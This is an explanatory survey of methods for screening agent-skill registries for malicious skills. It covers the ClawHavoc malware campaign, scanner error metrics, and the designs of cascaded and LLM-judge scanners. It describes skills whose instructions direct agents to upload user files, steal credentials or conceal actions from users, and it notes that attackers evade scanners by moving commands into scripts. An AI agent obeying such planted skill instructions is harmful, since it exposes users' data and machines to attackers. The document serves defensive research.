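# Screening large collections of agent skills for malicious code and instructions: methods and their errors

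## Agent skills, the registries that host them, and how screening is measured

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads to gain a capability. The agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it run commands on a user's computer, read and write files there, and call web services. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 as an open specification. Nine months later, public repositories on GitHub held millions of skill files, according to *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of skills from the site. People find and install skills through registries, which are public sites that host or index them.

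A small share of these skills are malicious, built to steal passwords, for example, or to give a stranger control of the machine. Registries hold too many skills for people to read one by one, so several registries rely on scanners, automated tools that examine a skill and return findings (single suspicious features), a score or a verdict. A flag from a scanner marks a skill as deserving a block or a closer look, but doesn't prove malice. The practical task is triage, which means sorting skills into those to pass, review or block, so that intensive examination goes where the registry most needs it.

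### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public document that defines the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a short block of metadata, called the frontmatter, which must give the skill's name and describe what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow as ordinary text in any form. An author may add folders of scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to read, and assets such as templates or data files.

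An agent loads a skill in three stages. When the agent starts, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a task appears to match a description, the agent loads that skill's full SKILL.md, which the specification advises authors to keep under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only when the task requires them. Someone who reads only SKILL.md before installing a skill may therefore miss material that the agent later uses.

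A harmless skill might summarise CSV files, the plain-text tables that spreadsheets export. Its description would tell the agent to use it when someone asks for an overview of a table, and its instructions would tell the agent to open the file, run a bundled script that computes averages, and write a short report. An attacker could corrupt this skill in two ways.

The code channel consists of the skill's bundled scripts. The attacker leaves the instructions unchanged and adds a few lines to the averaging script that send the table to an outside server. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a skill presented as a calculator contained code that connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the machine.

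The instruction channel is the text that the agent obeys. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a CSV skill much like this one, whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an external address for "validation". The skill needs no script because the agent uploads the file itself. An antivirus engine that looks for known malicious code has nothing to match in an English sentence. On one test set of attacks written in natural language, Yang and colleagues found that the rule-based modes of two scanners caught 7.5% and 11.8% of the malicious skills. With a language model added, the same scanners caught 96.8% and 64.5%.

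Both channels are dangerous because an installed skill can direct a program that already has the user's privileges. Installing a skill means copying a folder to the place where the agent looks for skills, and it grants no new privileges. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skill then operates inside the agent's existing session, with whatever files, network access and credentials the agent already has.

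The frontmatter has an optional field, allowed-tools, that pre-approves the tools listed in it. In at least one major agent, this removes the confirmation prompt for those tools but does not block unlisted ones. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from two registries and could parse the frontmatter of 6,061. Only 770 of those declared any tools, and 59% of the declarations understated what the skill's files could do. Half of all the listings showed evidence that the skill could run shell commands, and 13% showed evidence that it could reach credentials. A scanner therefore cannot rely on what a skill declares, or treat powerful behaviour as a sign of malice, since so many ordinary skills show it.

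### ClawHavoc and the growth of the registries

ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that suddenly became popular in early 2026. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills that ClawHub held at the start of February. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those appeared to come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

The attackers disguised the campaign's skills as tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and software updaters, and gave them professional-looking documentation. In a "Prerequisites" section, they told users to first install another program, which was malware that stole passwords and other sensitive data. Because the malware was hosted on an outside site, a scanner that checked only the files in the skill's folder would have found an installation instruction but no malicious program.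 On Windows, the attackers also put the malware in a password-protected archive, which antivirus tools cannot open. The six skills outside the campaign used other methods, including a back door hidden in the middle of otherwise working code.

VirusTotal (2026), a service that pools the verdicts of many antivirus engines, reported on 2 February that it had analysed 314 skills from a single ClawHub user who consistently used them to deliver malware. By 16 February Koi had raised its own count of malicious skills to 824, in a registry that had grown past 10,700. These are counts of skills, not attackers, and one group with a template can publish hundreds of near-copies. Early ClawHub was also not typical of other registries. Liu and colleagues crawled two others in January and confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380.

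Growth soon made Koi's complete audit hard to repeat. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 listings on ClawHub on 20 March, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Yang and colleagues later crawled 85,130. SkillsMP, which indexes skills from public GitHub repositories, grew from 73,193 in January to more than four million skill files by the time Yang and colleagues wrote. The number of distinct skills must be much lower, because people freely copy skills from one repository to another.

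### Which scanners the registries run

ClawHub has changed its scanners several times. OpenClaw says that people tried to publish skills containing known malware as soon as the registry opened, and that it started using VirusTotal so it could flag those skills and ban their publishers. Antivirus engines could not judge whether a skill's instructions matched its stated purpose, so OpenClaw added SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA.

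Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe the arrangement as it stood on 31 May 2026. Three scanners examined each skill:

- A set of static rules searched the text and code for dangerous patterns. Static analysis means examining files without running them.
- VirusTotal checked the bundled files against around seventy antivirus engines and reputation services.
- SkillSpector combined static checks with a language model's reading of the instructions and declared capabilities.

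An LLM judge called ClawScan then weighed the results from all three scanners and issued a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. An LLM judge is a large language model that reads a skill, or the findings about it, and decides whether it is malicious. None of the three scanners fully observed what happens when an agent uses the skill. Observing this requires behavioural verification, which means running the skill in an isolated environment and recording what it does.

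ClawHub has since added A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), Tencent's scanner, which uses a language-model agent to inspect the files in stages. An earlier copy of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page, which explains the checks to users, lists VirusTotal, SkillSpector and A.I.G, but a later copy omits VirusTotal. Error rates measured on ClawHub's scanners in spring may therefore describe a combination that the registry no longer shows.

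The web company Vercel operates the registry skills.sh, where three outside firms, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the skills. The registry held over 60,000 skills when the audits began in early 2026, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. The site hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and leaderboard, but anyone with the direct address can still reach them and sees a warning. According to skills.sh, it entirely excludes only skills that fail every firm's audit.

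SkillsMP, by far the largest of these registries, runs no security scanner. Its *Claude Skills Marketplace* mentions a minimum of two GitHub stars and some basic quality checks, and advises users to read the code themselves.

| Registry | Latest size found | Source of the count | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsMP | over 4 million skill files (2026) | Yang and colleagues | none |
| ClawHub | 85,130 skills crawled (2026) | Yang and colleagues | SkillSpector, A.I.G, ClawScan |
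| skills.sh | over 60,000 skills (early 2026) | Vercel | Gen, Socket, Snyk |
| skills.rest | 25,187 skills (January 2026) | Liu and colleagues | none |

### How to measure a scanner's errors

Researchers score a scanner by running it on skills and comparing its output with labels they treat as correct, called the ground truth. Some of these labels come from people who examined each skill. Others are silver labels, which an automated system assigned and no person confirmed, such as ClawScan's verdicts. The skills may be wild samples from public registries or synthetic ones that researchers built for the test.

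Each skill falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a malicious skill that the scanner flags, and a false negative is a malicious skill that it misses. A false positive is a benign skill that it flags, and a true negative is a benign skill that it passes.

Yang and colleagues give all four counts for each scanner they tested. One of them, skill-vetter, is itself an agent skill that guides a coding agent through a security review. Running on the language model Qwen3.6, it flagged 822 malicious skills and missed 62, and it flagged 37 benign skills and passed 552. The usual measures follow from these counts:

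- **Recall** is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags: 822 of 884, or 93.0%.
- **False-positive rate (FPR)** is the share of benign skills that it flags: 37 of 589, or 6.3%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged skills that are malicious: 822 of 859, or 95.7%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and comes to 0.943 here. It is high only when both are high.

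Any one of these figures alone can make a scanner look better than it is. In the same test, ClawHub's own static rules flagged no benign skills, so their precision was 100%, but they caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones, which gave them an F1 of 0.139.

Recall and FPR also depend on the operating point, the threshold chosen for the scanner, so a recall figure means little without the FPR at the same threshold. A.I.G starts from a safety score of 100 and subtracts a penalty for each finding. It gives no final verdict, so Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked if it scored 60 or below. Raising the cutoff to 80 would block all of those skills and others too, so neither recall nor the FPR could fall.

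Precision depends on one thing more: prevalence, the share of all skills in the collection that are malicious. The relation is

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of the whole collection that is malicious and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that is benign and flagged.

Suppose a scanner has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and a registry holds 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious (a prevalence of 1%). The scanner flags 90 of the malicious skills and 990 of the 9,900 benign ones. Of its 1,080 flags, 90 are correct, a precision of 8.3%. On a test set split evenly between malicious and benign skills, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of 90%.

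Yang and colleagues tested on a collection in which 60% of the skills were malicious, a far higher share than in any registry. The precision and F1 they report depend on that share. Recall and FPR are defined independently of it, so they are better estimates of performance on a registry, provided that its skills resemble those in the test.

The formula also shows that when malicious skills are rare, lowering the FPR can improve precision much more than raising recall. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 8.3% to 9.2%. Cutting the FPR from 10% to 1% lifts it to 48%, because the false alarms fall from 990 to 99. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides these differences, since a scanner that never flags anything would be 99% accurate on the same registry.

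Researchers use a further measure, Cohen's kappa, to compare two raters, whether people or scanners, when neither is known to be right. It removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two scanners each flag 100 of 1,000 skills, with 50 in common, they agree on 900 skills, or 90%. But two scanners that each flagged 10% at random would agree on about 82%, mostly by both passing the same skills. Kappa divides the agreement above chance (0.90 − 0.82) by the maximum possible above chance (1 − 0.82), which gives 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

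There are five competing views on how to screen skill registries. The first is to flag skills broadly, so that the initial pass misses few attacks, and then clear the harmless ones in stages. The second is to keep alarms few enough for people to read, because reviewers have limited time. The third is stricter and counts a skill as malicious only when someone has run it and seen it misbehave. The fourth is to judge a skill in the context of the project it belongs to. The fifth is to publish several signals side by side instead of a single verdict.

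## The first view: flag widely, then clear the innocent in stages

People who hold the first view think the opening stage should flag almost everything suspicious, and slower, more expensive stages should then remove the false alarms. This sequence of filters is called a cascade. Their reason is that a later check can correct a false alarm, but a malicious skill that the scanner passes is normally not examined again, and people can install it.

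*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) argues explicitly that a security scanner does more harm by missing a vulnerability than by raising a spurious warning. The paper introduces SkillAudit, a tool that assesses a skill before someone installs it. SkillAudit first has a language model search the whole skill for 21 patterns of risk. To test this stage, experts planted 186 risks in 29 skills. The model found 169 of them, including 64 of the 66 most severe, and made 50 spurious reports. A second stage builds a task around each finding and runs it in an isolated environment to see whether an agent actually takes the risky step. This stage rechecks spurious reports but not missed risks, because SkillAudit builds tasks only for risks it has reported.

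Single scanners tend to avoid one kind of error by making more of the other. *MalSkillBench* (2026) is a test collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. On this collection, Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 92.7% of the malicious skills but flagged 1,465 benign ones, while VirusTotal caught 21.6% and flagged only 4 benign ones. On the first view, Cisco's scanner makes the better opening stage, because later stages can work through its false alarms but would never receive the roughly 3,100 malicious skills that VirusTotal missed.

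### How errors pass through a cascade

In a two-stage cascade, a skill stays flagged only if both stages flag it. The error rates multiply:

cascade recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2

cascade FPR = FPR of stage 1 × FPR of stage 2

The rates for stage 2 cover only the skills that reach it. Since no rate can exceed 1, each later stage either lowers the cascade's recall or leaves it unchanged, so the cascade's recall can't exceed that of its first stage.

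Suppose the first stage has a recall of 99% and an FPR of 20%, and the second keeps 95% of the malicious skills it receives and 10% of the benign ones. In a registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, the first stage flags 99 malicious skills and 1,980 benign ones. After the second stage, about 94 malicious and 198 benign skills remain. Precision rises from 4.8% to 32%, but the second stage clears about five malicious skills. The first view depends on later stages achieving at least this good a balance between clearing benign skills and missing malicious ones.

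### SkillSieve: rules, then questions, then a jury

SkillSieve, which appeared in April 2026, has three layers. The first uses no language model. It searches the text for suspicious patterns such as encoded commands, credential theft and instructions for the agent to hide something from the user. It also parses scripts into syntax trees, which represent the structure of code, and checks metadata for oddities such as lookalike characters in a skill's name. It computes a risk score from these features and passes skills that score at least 0.3 to the second layer. On a $440 single-board computer, the first layer processed 49,592 ClawHub skills in 31 minutes and flagged 6,871 (13.9%).

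The threshold is low because some disguised attacks receive low scores. The developers tested five ways of hiding credential theft. Attacks that encoded their commands scored 0.35 and attacks split across several files scored 0.40, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed both.

The developers chose 0.3 by comparing thresholds on F2, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

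In counts, the F2 score equals 5 × TP / (5 × TP + 4 × FN + FP), where TP, FN and FP are the numbers of true positives, false negatives and false positives. Each false negative adds four times as much to the denominator as a false positive, and it also means one fewer true positive.

SkillSieve's benchmark has 390 labelled skills, 55 malicious and 335 benign. At a threshold of 0.3, the first layer caught all 55 malicious skills and flagged about 106 benign ones, for an F2 of 0.72. A stricter threshold that missed one malicious skill would have to remove about six false alarms to keep the same F2, or about three to keep the same F1. F2 therefore favours recall only moderately, and someone who thinks a missed attack is as bad as a hundred false alarms would need to weight recall much more heavily.

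The second layer puts four separate questions to a language model:

- Do the instructions match the skill's stated purpose?
- Does that purpose justify the permissions and credentials the skill requests?
- Does the skill conceal any of its behaviour?
- Do the scripts do what SKILL.md describes?

The developers compared this method with a single broad question on an earlier benchmark of 400 skills, 89 of them malicious. With the single question, the system raised no false alarms but missed 36 malicious skills. With four questions, it missed 13 and raised 25 false alarms. One skill that the single question missed was described as a cryptocurrency trading tool. When asked about permissions, the model reported that the skill requested an OpenAI key although it had no AI function. When asked about concealment, it found instructions to suppress the transaction log. The broad question had led the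 model to judge the tool by whether it sounded legitimate.

Uncertain cases go to the third layer, a jury of three language models from different companies. Each model gives a verdict independently. If they disagree, each receives the others' evidence and votes again, and the majority decides. If there is still no majority, the skill goes to a person. In a trial on 20 borderline skills, 18 reached the jury. The models agreed at once on 11 of these and disagreed on the other seven. After the second vote, they agreed on three, reached a majority on two and had no majority on the last two. The developers' annotator had also found those last two hard to classify.

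On the 390-skill benchmark, false positives fell from about 106 after the first layer (an FPR of about 32%) to 28 after the second (8.4%) and 5 after the jury (1.5%). Recall fell from 1.000 to 0.945 because the later layers cleared 3 of the 55 malicious skills. Precision rose from 34% to 91%, but 14% of the benchmark's skills are malicious. At a prevalence of 1%, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of about 39%, still far above the 3% from the first layer alone.

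ClawVet, a scanner that matches patterns with no later stage, did much worse on the earlier 400-skill benchmark. Its precision was 32.9% and its F1 was 0.421, which imply that it caught about 58% of the malicious skills and flagged about a third of the benign ones. SkillSieve's first layer flagged 20% of the benign skills on that benchmark and missed only one malicious skill. Flagging widely therefore does not guarantee high recall, since a scanner can flag many benign skills and still miss malicious ones.

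Outside testers found lower recall for SkillSieve. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on confirmed malicious skills from ClawHub and 22 benign ones. SkillSieve flagged 56 (81%) of the 69 malicious skills for which the paper gives its verdicts. ClawVet flagged 20. Each scanner flagged one benign skill. The group's companion paper, *SkillVetBench* (2026), gives SkillSieve's miss rate as 15%, but this figure matches only the results for skills that inject system commands, where SkillSieve missed 4 of 27.

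### SkillScreen: choosing the recall first

SkillSieve's developers chose a threshold and then measured recall. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) instead require the screen to catch 99% of malicious skills and accept whatever false positive rate that requires.

SkillScreen, published in October 2026, is a decision model, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers without writing any text. It treats screening as a problem of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text supports another. The first text is the skill's SKILL.md, and the second is always the same sentence: "This AI agent skill is malicious." The model produces one number for each of three relations: *e* if SKILL.md supports the sentence, *c* if it contradicts it, and *n* if it does neither. The skill's score is

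score = exp(*e*) / (exp(*c*) + exp(*e*) + exp(*n*))

For example, the score is about 0.84 when *e* = 2, *c* = 0 and *n* = −1. Huang and colleagues started from a two-billion-parameter model and left its main body unchanged. They used labelled skills to train only a set of small added components and the final scoring layer, about 2.2 million parameters in total, so that malicious skills would score near 1 and benign ones near 0.

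They set the threshold using a validation set, a group of labelled skills kept apart from training. They choose the highest threshold that still catches 99% of the malicious skills in this set and fix it before scoring any test skill. In their main experiment, the threshold is between 0.008 and 0.018, so a skill can go to review even when its estimated chance of being malicious is below 2%.

A screen can only use such a low threshold if its scores are finely graded. Huang and colleagues also asked general language models for the probability that each skill was malicious, but the answers took only between 13 and 60 distinct values. Many benign skills shared the same score, so the first threshold that reached 99% recall also flagged a large group of them. Every judge tested flagged at least 87% of benign skills at that recall, while SkillScreen needed to flag about 23%.

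Huang and colleagues tested SkillScreen on MaliciousSkillBench, which combines 9,740 skills from eleven sources. They split the skills in three ways. The table gives averages over five training runs at both the fixed threshold and an ordinary threshold of 0.5.

| Test skills | Recall, fixed threshold | FPR, fixed threshold | Recall at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, same sources as in training | 99.0% | 6.8% | 98.1% | 1.7% |
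| Attack families absent from training | 98.9% | 21.4% | 95.6% | 3.3% |
| Sources absent from training | 99.4% | 59.2% | 97.3% | 36.0% |

Recall stayed close to the target in every test, but the false positive rate varied almost ninefold. A fixed recall target therefore leaves the amount of review work uncertain. If a registry starts to receive unfamiliar kinds of benign skills, its review queue could grow several times over with no change in the number of attacks.

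SkillScreen's main version reads only SKILL.md, so it can't detect an attack that exists only in a bundled script. Huang and colleagues tested this weakness by rewriting 200 malicious skills. Rewording every sentence but leaving the commands in place barely changed recall. Moving the commands into scripts and describing them in neutral language, which an attacker can do without access to the model, lowered recall from 99.8% to 87.0% at the fixed threshold and from 96.6% to 67.5% at a threshold of 0.5.

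A second version, which also reads the supporting files, reached 99.0% recall with an FPR of 0.33% on 811 packages. However, the packages all came from one source, which also supplied its training data, and the result comes from a single training run. It is therefore weak evidence that the FPR would be the same across a whole registry.

### What the clearing stages lose

Huang and colleagues tested whether a second stage could clear SkillScreen's false alarms. They sent the flagged skills to GPT-5.5 and kept only those it also called malicious. On unseen attack families, the false positive rate fell from 21.4% to 0.6%, but recall fell from 98.9% to 71.8%. GPT-5.5 alone had caught 72.1%, so nearly all the benefit of the high-recall first stage disappeared.

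In a registry of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, a screener with these rates would either catch 99 malicious skills with about 2,100 false alarms or catch 72 with about 60. Some registries might prefer the second outcome, but it is inconsistent with the first view because the cascade clears 27 malicious skills that it had already flagged.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, had the same problem when looking for accidental security flaws rather than malice. Their scanner flagged 848 skills for possible code vulnerabilities, and manual review confirmed 315, a precision of 37.1%. They then tried several automatic ways to clear the false alarms. A filter for known harmless patterns kept 99.7% of the real flaws but raised precision only to 41.9%. A language model that read the few lines around each finding reached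 60.0% precision and kept 90.5% of the flaws. Another that read the whole function reached 66.5% precision but kept only 63.5% of the flaws. The researchers ended up reviewing every flagged case by hand.

SkillSieve's later layers did better, clearing only 3 of 55 malicious skills. Its four questions may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5 received one general prompt and, like the single question in SkillSieve's earlier test, rarely flagged benign skills but missed many malicious ones. The test sets differed, so a firm comparison isn't possible. Still, it seems clear that the clearing stage needs as much attention to recall as the first stage, and that a low false-positive rate isn't enough to make a judge suitable for clearing skills.

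The opening stage can fail without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues used a quick text search to decide which skills deserved deeper analysis, and later checked the skills it had discarded. They estimated that the search had kept only about 89% of the vulnerable skills. Nearly all the misses occurred because the search had skipped JavaScript files with the extensions .mjs and .cjs. Reviewing the flagged skills more carefully would not have revealed the gap. A registry that runs a cascade therefore needs to examine a sample of the skills it passes, even though almost all of them will be harmless.

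### How much 55 malicious skills can establish

SkillSieve's first layer missed none of the 55 malicious skills in its benchmark, but it could still miss some in a registry. If its true recall were 94.7%, it would catch all 55 about one time in twenty, because 0.947^55 is about 0.05. So at 95% confidence, the first layer could miss up to 5.3% of attacks. The whole cascade caught 52 of the 55, which gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of roughly 85% to 98%.

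Both calculations probably understate the uncertainty. They assume that the developers fixed the threshold before seeing the 55 test skills, but tuning it on those skills favours a value that happens to fit that sample. They also assume that the samples are independent, but 55 skills that include near-copies from one campaign provide less information than 55 separate attacks.

Even a large sample can leave the FPR at 99% recall uncertain. Huang and colleagues had 1,500 malicious skills in their main test, but the threshold for 99% recall depends on only the 15 or so with the lowest scores. Their 95% interval for the FPR at that recall runs from 13.5% to 37.0%. A registry that planned its review staff around the central estimate of 22.6% could need over 50% more reviewers if the true rate is near the top of that interval.

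### Who reviews the flags

SkillScreen sends everything it flags to human reviewers. Huang and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 1% its precision would be 4.5%, so a reviewer would open about 22 skills for each malicious one. On the 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues crawled, an FPR of 21.4% would mean around 18,000 false alarms. Li and colleagues needed about two person-months to label 3,428 flagged cases, some of them twice. Those cases concerned accidental flaws, and judging malice could take more or less time. At a similar pace, one reviewer would need most of a year to check 18,000 skills, and new skills and versions would keep arriving during that time.

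SkillSieve needs far less human review because software makes almost all the final decisions, and people see only the cases on which the jury can't agree. If its benchmark false positive rate of 1.5% held for the 49,592 skills it scanned, about 740 harmless ones would still be flagged at the end, and a registry would have to block them without review or find someone to read them.

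## The second view: keep alarms few enough for people to read

People who hold the second view want to limit how much reviewers have to read. Someone has to read a flagged skill before a registry can fairly remove it, and registries have few people to do that. They therefore think a scanner should flag a short list of skills, most of them malicious, and use few enough resources to run on every skill.

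Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills. The reports advised against installing 45.8% of the skills, or about 38,700. That is too many for any review team to read, and warnings on nearly half of all skills give users little information.

A scanner has to pass some skills that look slightly suspicious to keep its list of flagged skills short. Supporters of this view accept this because a flag doesn't protect users if no one has time to read it.

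### MalSkills: following data from one file to another

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill that poses as a troubleshooting tool. Its SKILL.md instructs the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle. A configuration file copies the user's Amazon cloud credentials into the bundle and supplies an upload address, and a script sends the bundle there. Each step could belong to a legitimate skill, so a scanner that flagged every credential read or every upload would raise many false alarms. MalSkills, released in March 2026, instead looks for the connection between the steps.

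MalSkills first extracts security-sensitive operations, such as running a command, reading a file, contacting a server or installing a package. It uses 2,665 rules to find these operations in code in ten programming languages. A language model then looks for operations the rules miss, including those that appear only as instructions in ordinary text. The model is instructed to report facts with line numbers and not to give a verdict. When the model keeps finding the same pattern, MalSkills drafts a new rule from it and tests the rule on separate skills before adding it.

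MalSkills then links the operations in a graph. It identifies the file, address or command involved in each operation and traces how values pass through variables, function calls and files. A language model fills gaps in the trace. For example, it can recognise that a variable called "token", the phrase "API key" in the instructions and a credentials field in a configuration file refer to the same secret. In the troubleshooting skill, the finished graph connects the credentials file to the data that the script uploads.

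Symbolic rules search this graph for known attack patterns, such as information theft, and count a match only if the operations are connected. A language model receives a summary of the relevant part of the graph, along with any matches, and judges whether the whole workflow is malicious.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 100 malicious skills and 100 popular benign ones. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and flagged 5 benign ones. When they removed the language model's final judgement, it caught 82 and flagged 49 benign ones. When they removed the symbolic attack patterns instead, the results didn't change. The list of alarms therefore stays short mainly because of the language model's judgement. Wang and colleagues defend the patterns as a way to reduce model calls and make large scans more stable.

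### 620 flags from 150,108 skills

Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620 of them (0.4%). Two of the researchers independently reviewed every flagged skill, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of about 65%. They confirmed 230 of 252 flags on ClawHub but only 25 of 97 on Skills Directory. Many of the false alarms were skills that installed software from the internet or used credentials to reach a remote service.

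Wang and colleagues say they can't compute the false-positive rate because they don't know how many of the 149,488 skills that MalSkills passed are benign. This uncertainty hardly affects the rate, which would be 0.147% if all of them were benign and 0.163% if a tenth were malicious.

Both figures are far below the 5% false-alarm rate on the benchmark. At that rate, a scan of this size would have produced about 7,500 false alarms. The popular skills in the benchmark may be harder to recognize as harmless than typical ones. Or MalSkills may have required stronger evidence to flag a skill in the large scan, in which case its recall was probably lower there too.

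A later test of MalSkills produced many more false alarms. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) ran it with five language models on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. Average recall was 93.7%, but average accuracy was only 67.0%, which implies that MalSkills flagged about 60% of the benign skills. The choice of model can't explain the difference, because both teams tried Claude Sonnet 4.6. With it, Wang and colleagues measured a recall of 70% and an FPR of 14%, while the later results imply 98% and 74%. A registry would need to test MalSkills on its own skills before relying on it for a short list of alarms.

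### Locate-and-Judge: reading only the passages that draw attention

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (June 2026), Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé present Locate-and-Judge, a scanner meant to reduce how much text a language model has to judge. It uses attention, the numerical weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a language model processes a later one. They reason that a malicious instruction works only if the agent follows it, and that the agent is unlikely to follow an instruction that receives little attention.

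The scanner works in four steps:

1. A parser divides the skill into passages, such as paragraphs, list items and code blocks.
2. A small language model reads the whole skill with a prompt to understand its operational instructions. The prompt tells the model not to judge whether the skill is malicious.
3. The scanner averages the attention that each token of the skill receives from the end of the prompt, adds up these averages within each passage, and keeps the five passages with the highest totals.
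4. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, estimates the probability that each of these passages contains a malicious instruction. The scanner flags the skill if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold.

In a laboratory test on 21 skills with planted attacks, the malicious passage ranked first in only 19% of the skills, but among the top five in 86% and the top ten in 95%. A keyword search also reached 86% with five passages but did no better with ten, because it never selects a passage that contains none of its keywords.

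Etteib and colleagues chose a threshold that gave no false alarms on their calibration skills because people would review every alarm and their time was limited. On the test skills, the scanner then caught 11 of the 21 attacks and flagged none of the 120 benign skills. The same judge caught 10 when it read every passage, so limiting it to five selected passages did not reduce recall. Most of the missed attacks were in passages that the judge had seen and cleared.

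The team then scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. The judge read an average of 660 tokens per skill, compared with 1,878 when it read each skill in full. The estimated cost of the scan fell from $76 to $34. That saving is useful for repeated scans but small compared with the cost of having trained people review hundreds of skills.

Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills, 258 from LobeHub and 101 from ClawHub. The paper describes these both as the total flagged and as a sample of the flags, so the full number may be higher. They include skills flagged only when the judge read the full text. The reviewers used four categories:

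- **Clearly malicious** (49 skills): the intent is obvious from the name or instructions, as when a title contains the word "stealer".
- **Hidden malicious** (82 skills): an apparently useful skill conceals an attack. One stock-analysis tool routed every request through a server that an attacker could monitor.
- **Offensive or dual-use** (80 skills): the skill is a tool for security research or simulated attacks and does not target its own user.
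- **False alarm** (27 skills): the skill is benign. Several of these warned users about malware.

The reviewers could not agree on the remaining 121. Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83% (131 confirmed malicious skills out of 158), but this excludes the disputed and dual-use skills, which people also had to read. Of all 359 skills reviewed, 36% were confirmed malicious. The share would be 70% if every disputed skill were also malicious.

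The next table shows how many of the 131 confirmed skills each method found.

| Threat class | Confirmed skills | Found by Locate-and-Judge | Found by the same judge reading the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly malicious | 49 | 41 (84%) | 44 (90%) |
| Hidden malicious | 82 | 68 (83%) | 37 (45%) |
| Both classes | 131 | 109 (83%) | 81 (62%) |

Reading less text helped most with hidden attacks. Etteib and colleagues suggest that pages of harmless documentation distract a judge that reads everything. But Locate-and-Judge missed 22 skills that the full-text scan found. In 13 of these, the parser had failed to separate an encoded installation command from the surrounding text.

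### SkillGate: a word search, then a judge

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a scanner that checks a skill as a developer installs it, when a false alarm would interrupt the developer's work. Like SkillSieve, it runs quick rules before a language model. The rules search the skill's text for 530 patterns, such as the path to a credentials file or an encoded command passed to a shell. If none matches, the scanner accepts the skill without calling the model.

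If a pattern matches, SkillGate extracts the surrounding text, up to 500 characters on each side. It sends up to 20 of these extracts, totalling at most 8,000 characters, to GPT-5.4-mini, which labels the skill safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence score. By default, SkillGate blocks skills labelled malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7. It quarantines suspicious skills or issues a warning, depending on the confidence.

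Yang, Fu and colleagues tested SkillGate on 1,500 benign skills from public repositories and 150 malicious ones made by hand. The word search alone caught 135 malicious skills but also flagged 406 benign ones (27.1%). Adding the judge cut false alarms to an average of 17 over three runs (1.13%), but it also cut recall from 90.0% to 76.9%. About two-thirds of the skills never reached the model, and SkillGate sent it 77% fewer tokens than a full scan of every file.

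The judge therefore removed 389 false alarms and missed 20 more attacks, which the researchers call a strongly favourable trade. That is a ratio of about 19 to 1 on a benchmark where 9% of the skills are malicious. At the same rates, in a registry of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, the judge would remove about 2,570 false alarms and miss 13 more attacks, a ratio of nearly 200 to 1. The main attraction of the second view is that a strict judge saves more reading for each attack it misses when attacks are rarer.

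The default threshold may still be too strict. Lowering it from 0.70 to about 0.14 raised recall to 82.4% and the FPR to only 1.33%. On this test set, the change caught about eight more attacks and added three false alarms. The researchers found the lower threshold using the test results, so the gain might be smaller on new skills. The number of false alarms also varied from 7 to 24 between runs on the same skills.

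### The block-grade false-positive rate

A false alarm is more disruptive when it blocks an installation than when it produces a mild warning that the developer can dismiss. Yang, Fu and colleagues therefore report a block-grade false-positive rate, the share of benign skills that a scanner flags at high or critical severity. SkillGate flagged 0.20% of benign skills at that level, which accounts for about 3 of its 17 false alarms.

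| Scanner | All false alarms among 1,500 benign skills | Block-grade false alarms | Recall, counting all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 17 (1.13%) | 3 (0.20%) | 76.9% |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 11 (0.73%) | 11 (0.73%) | 18.0% |
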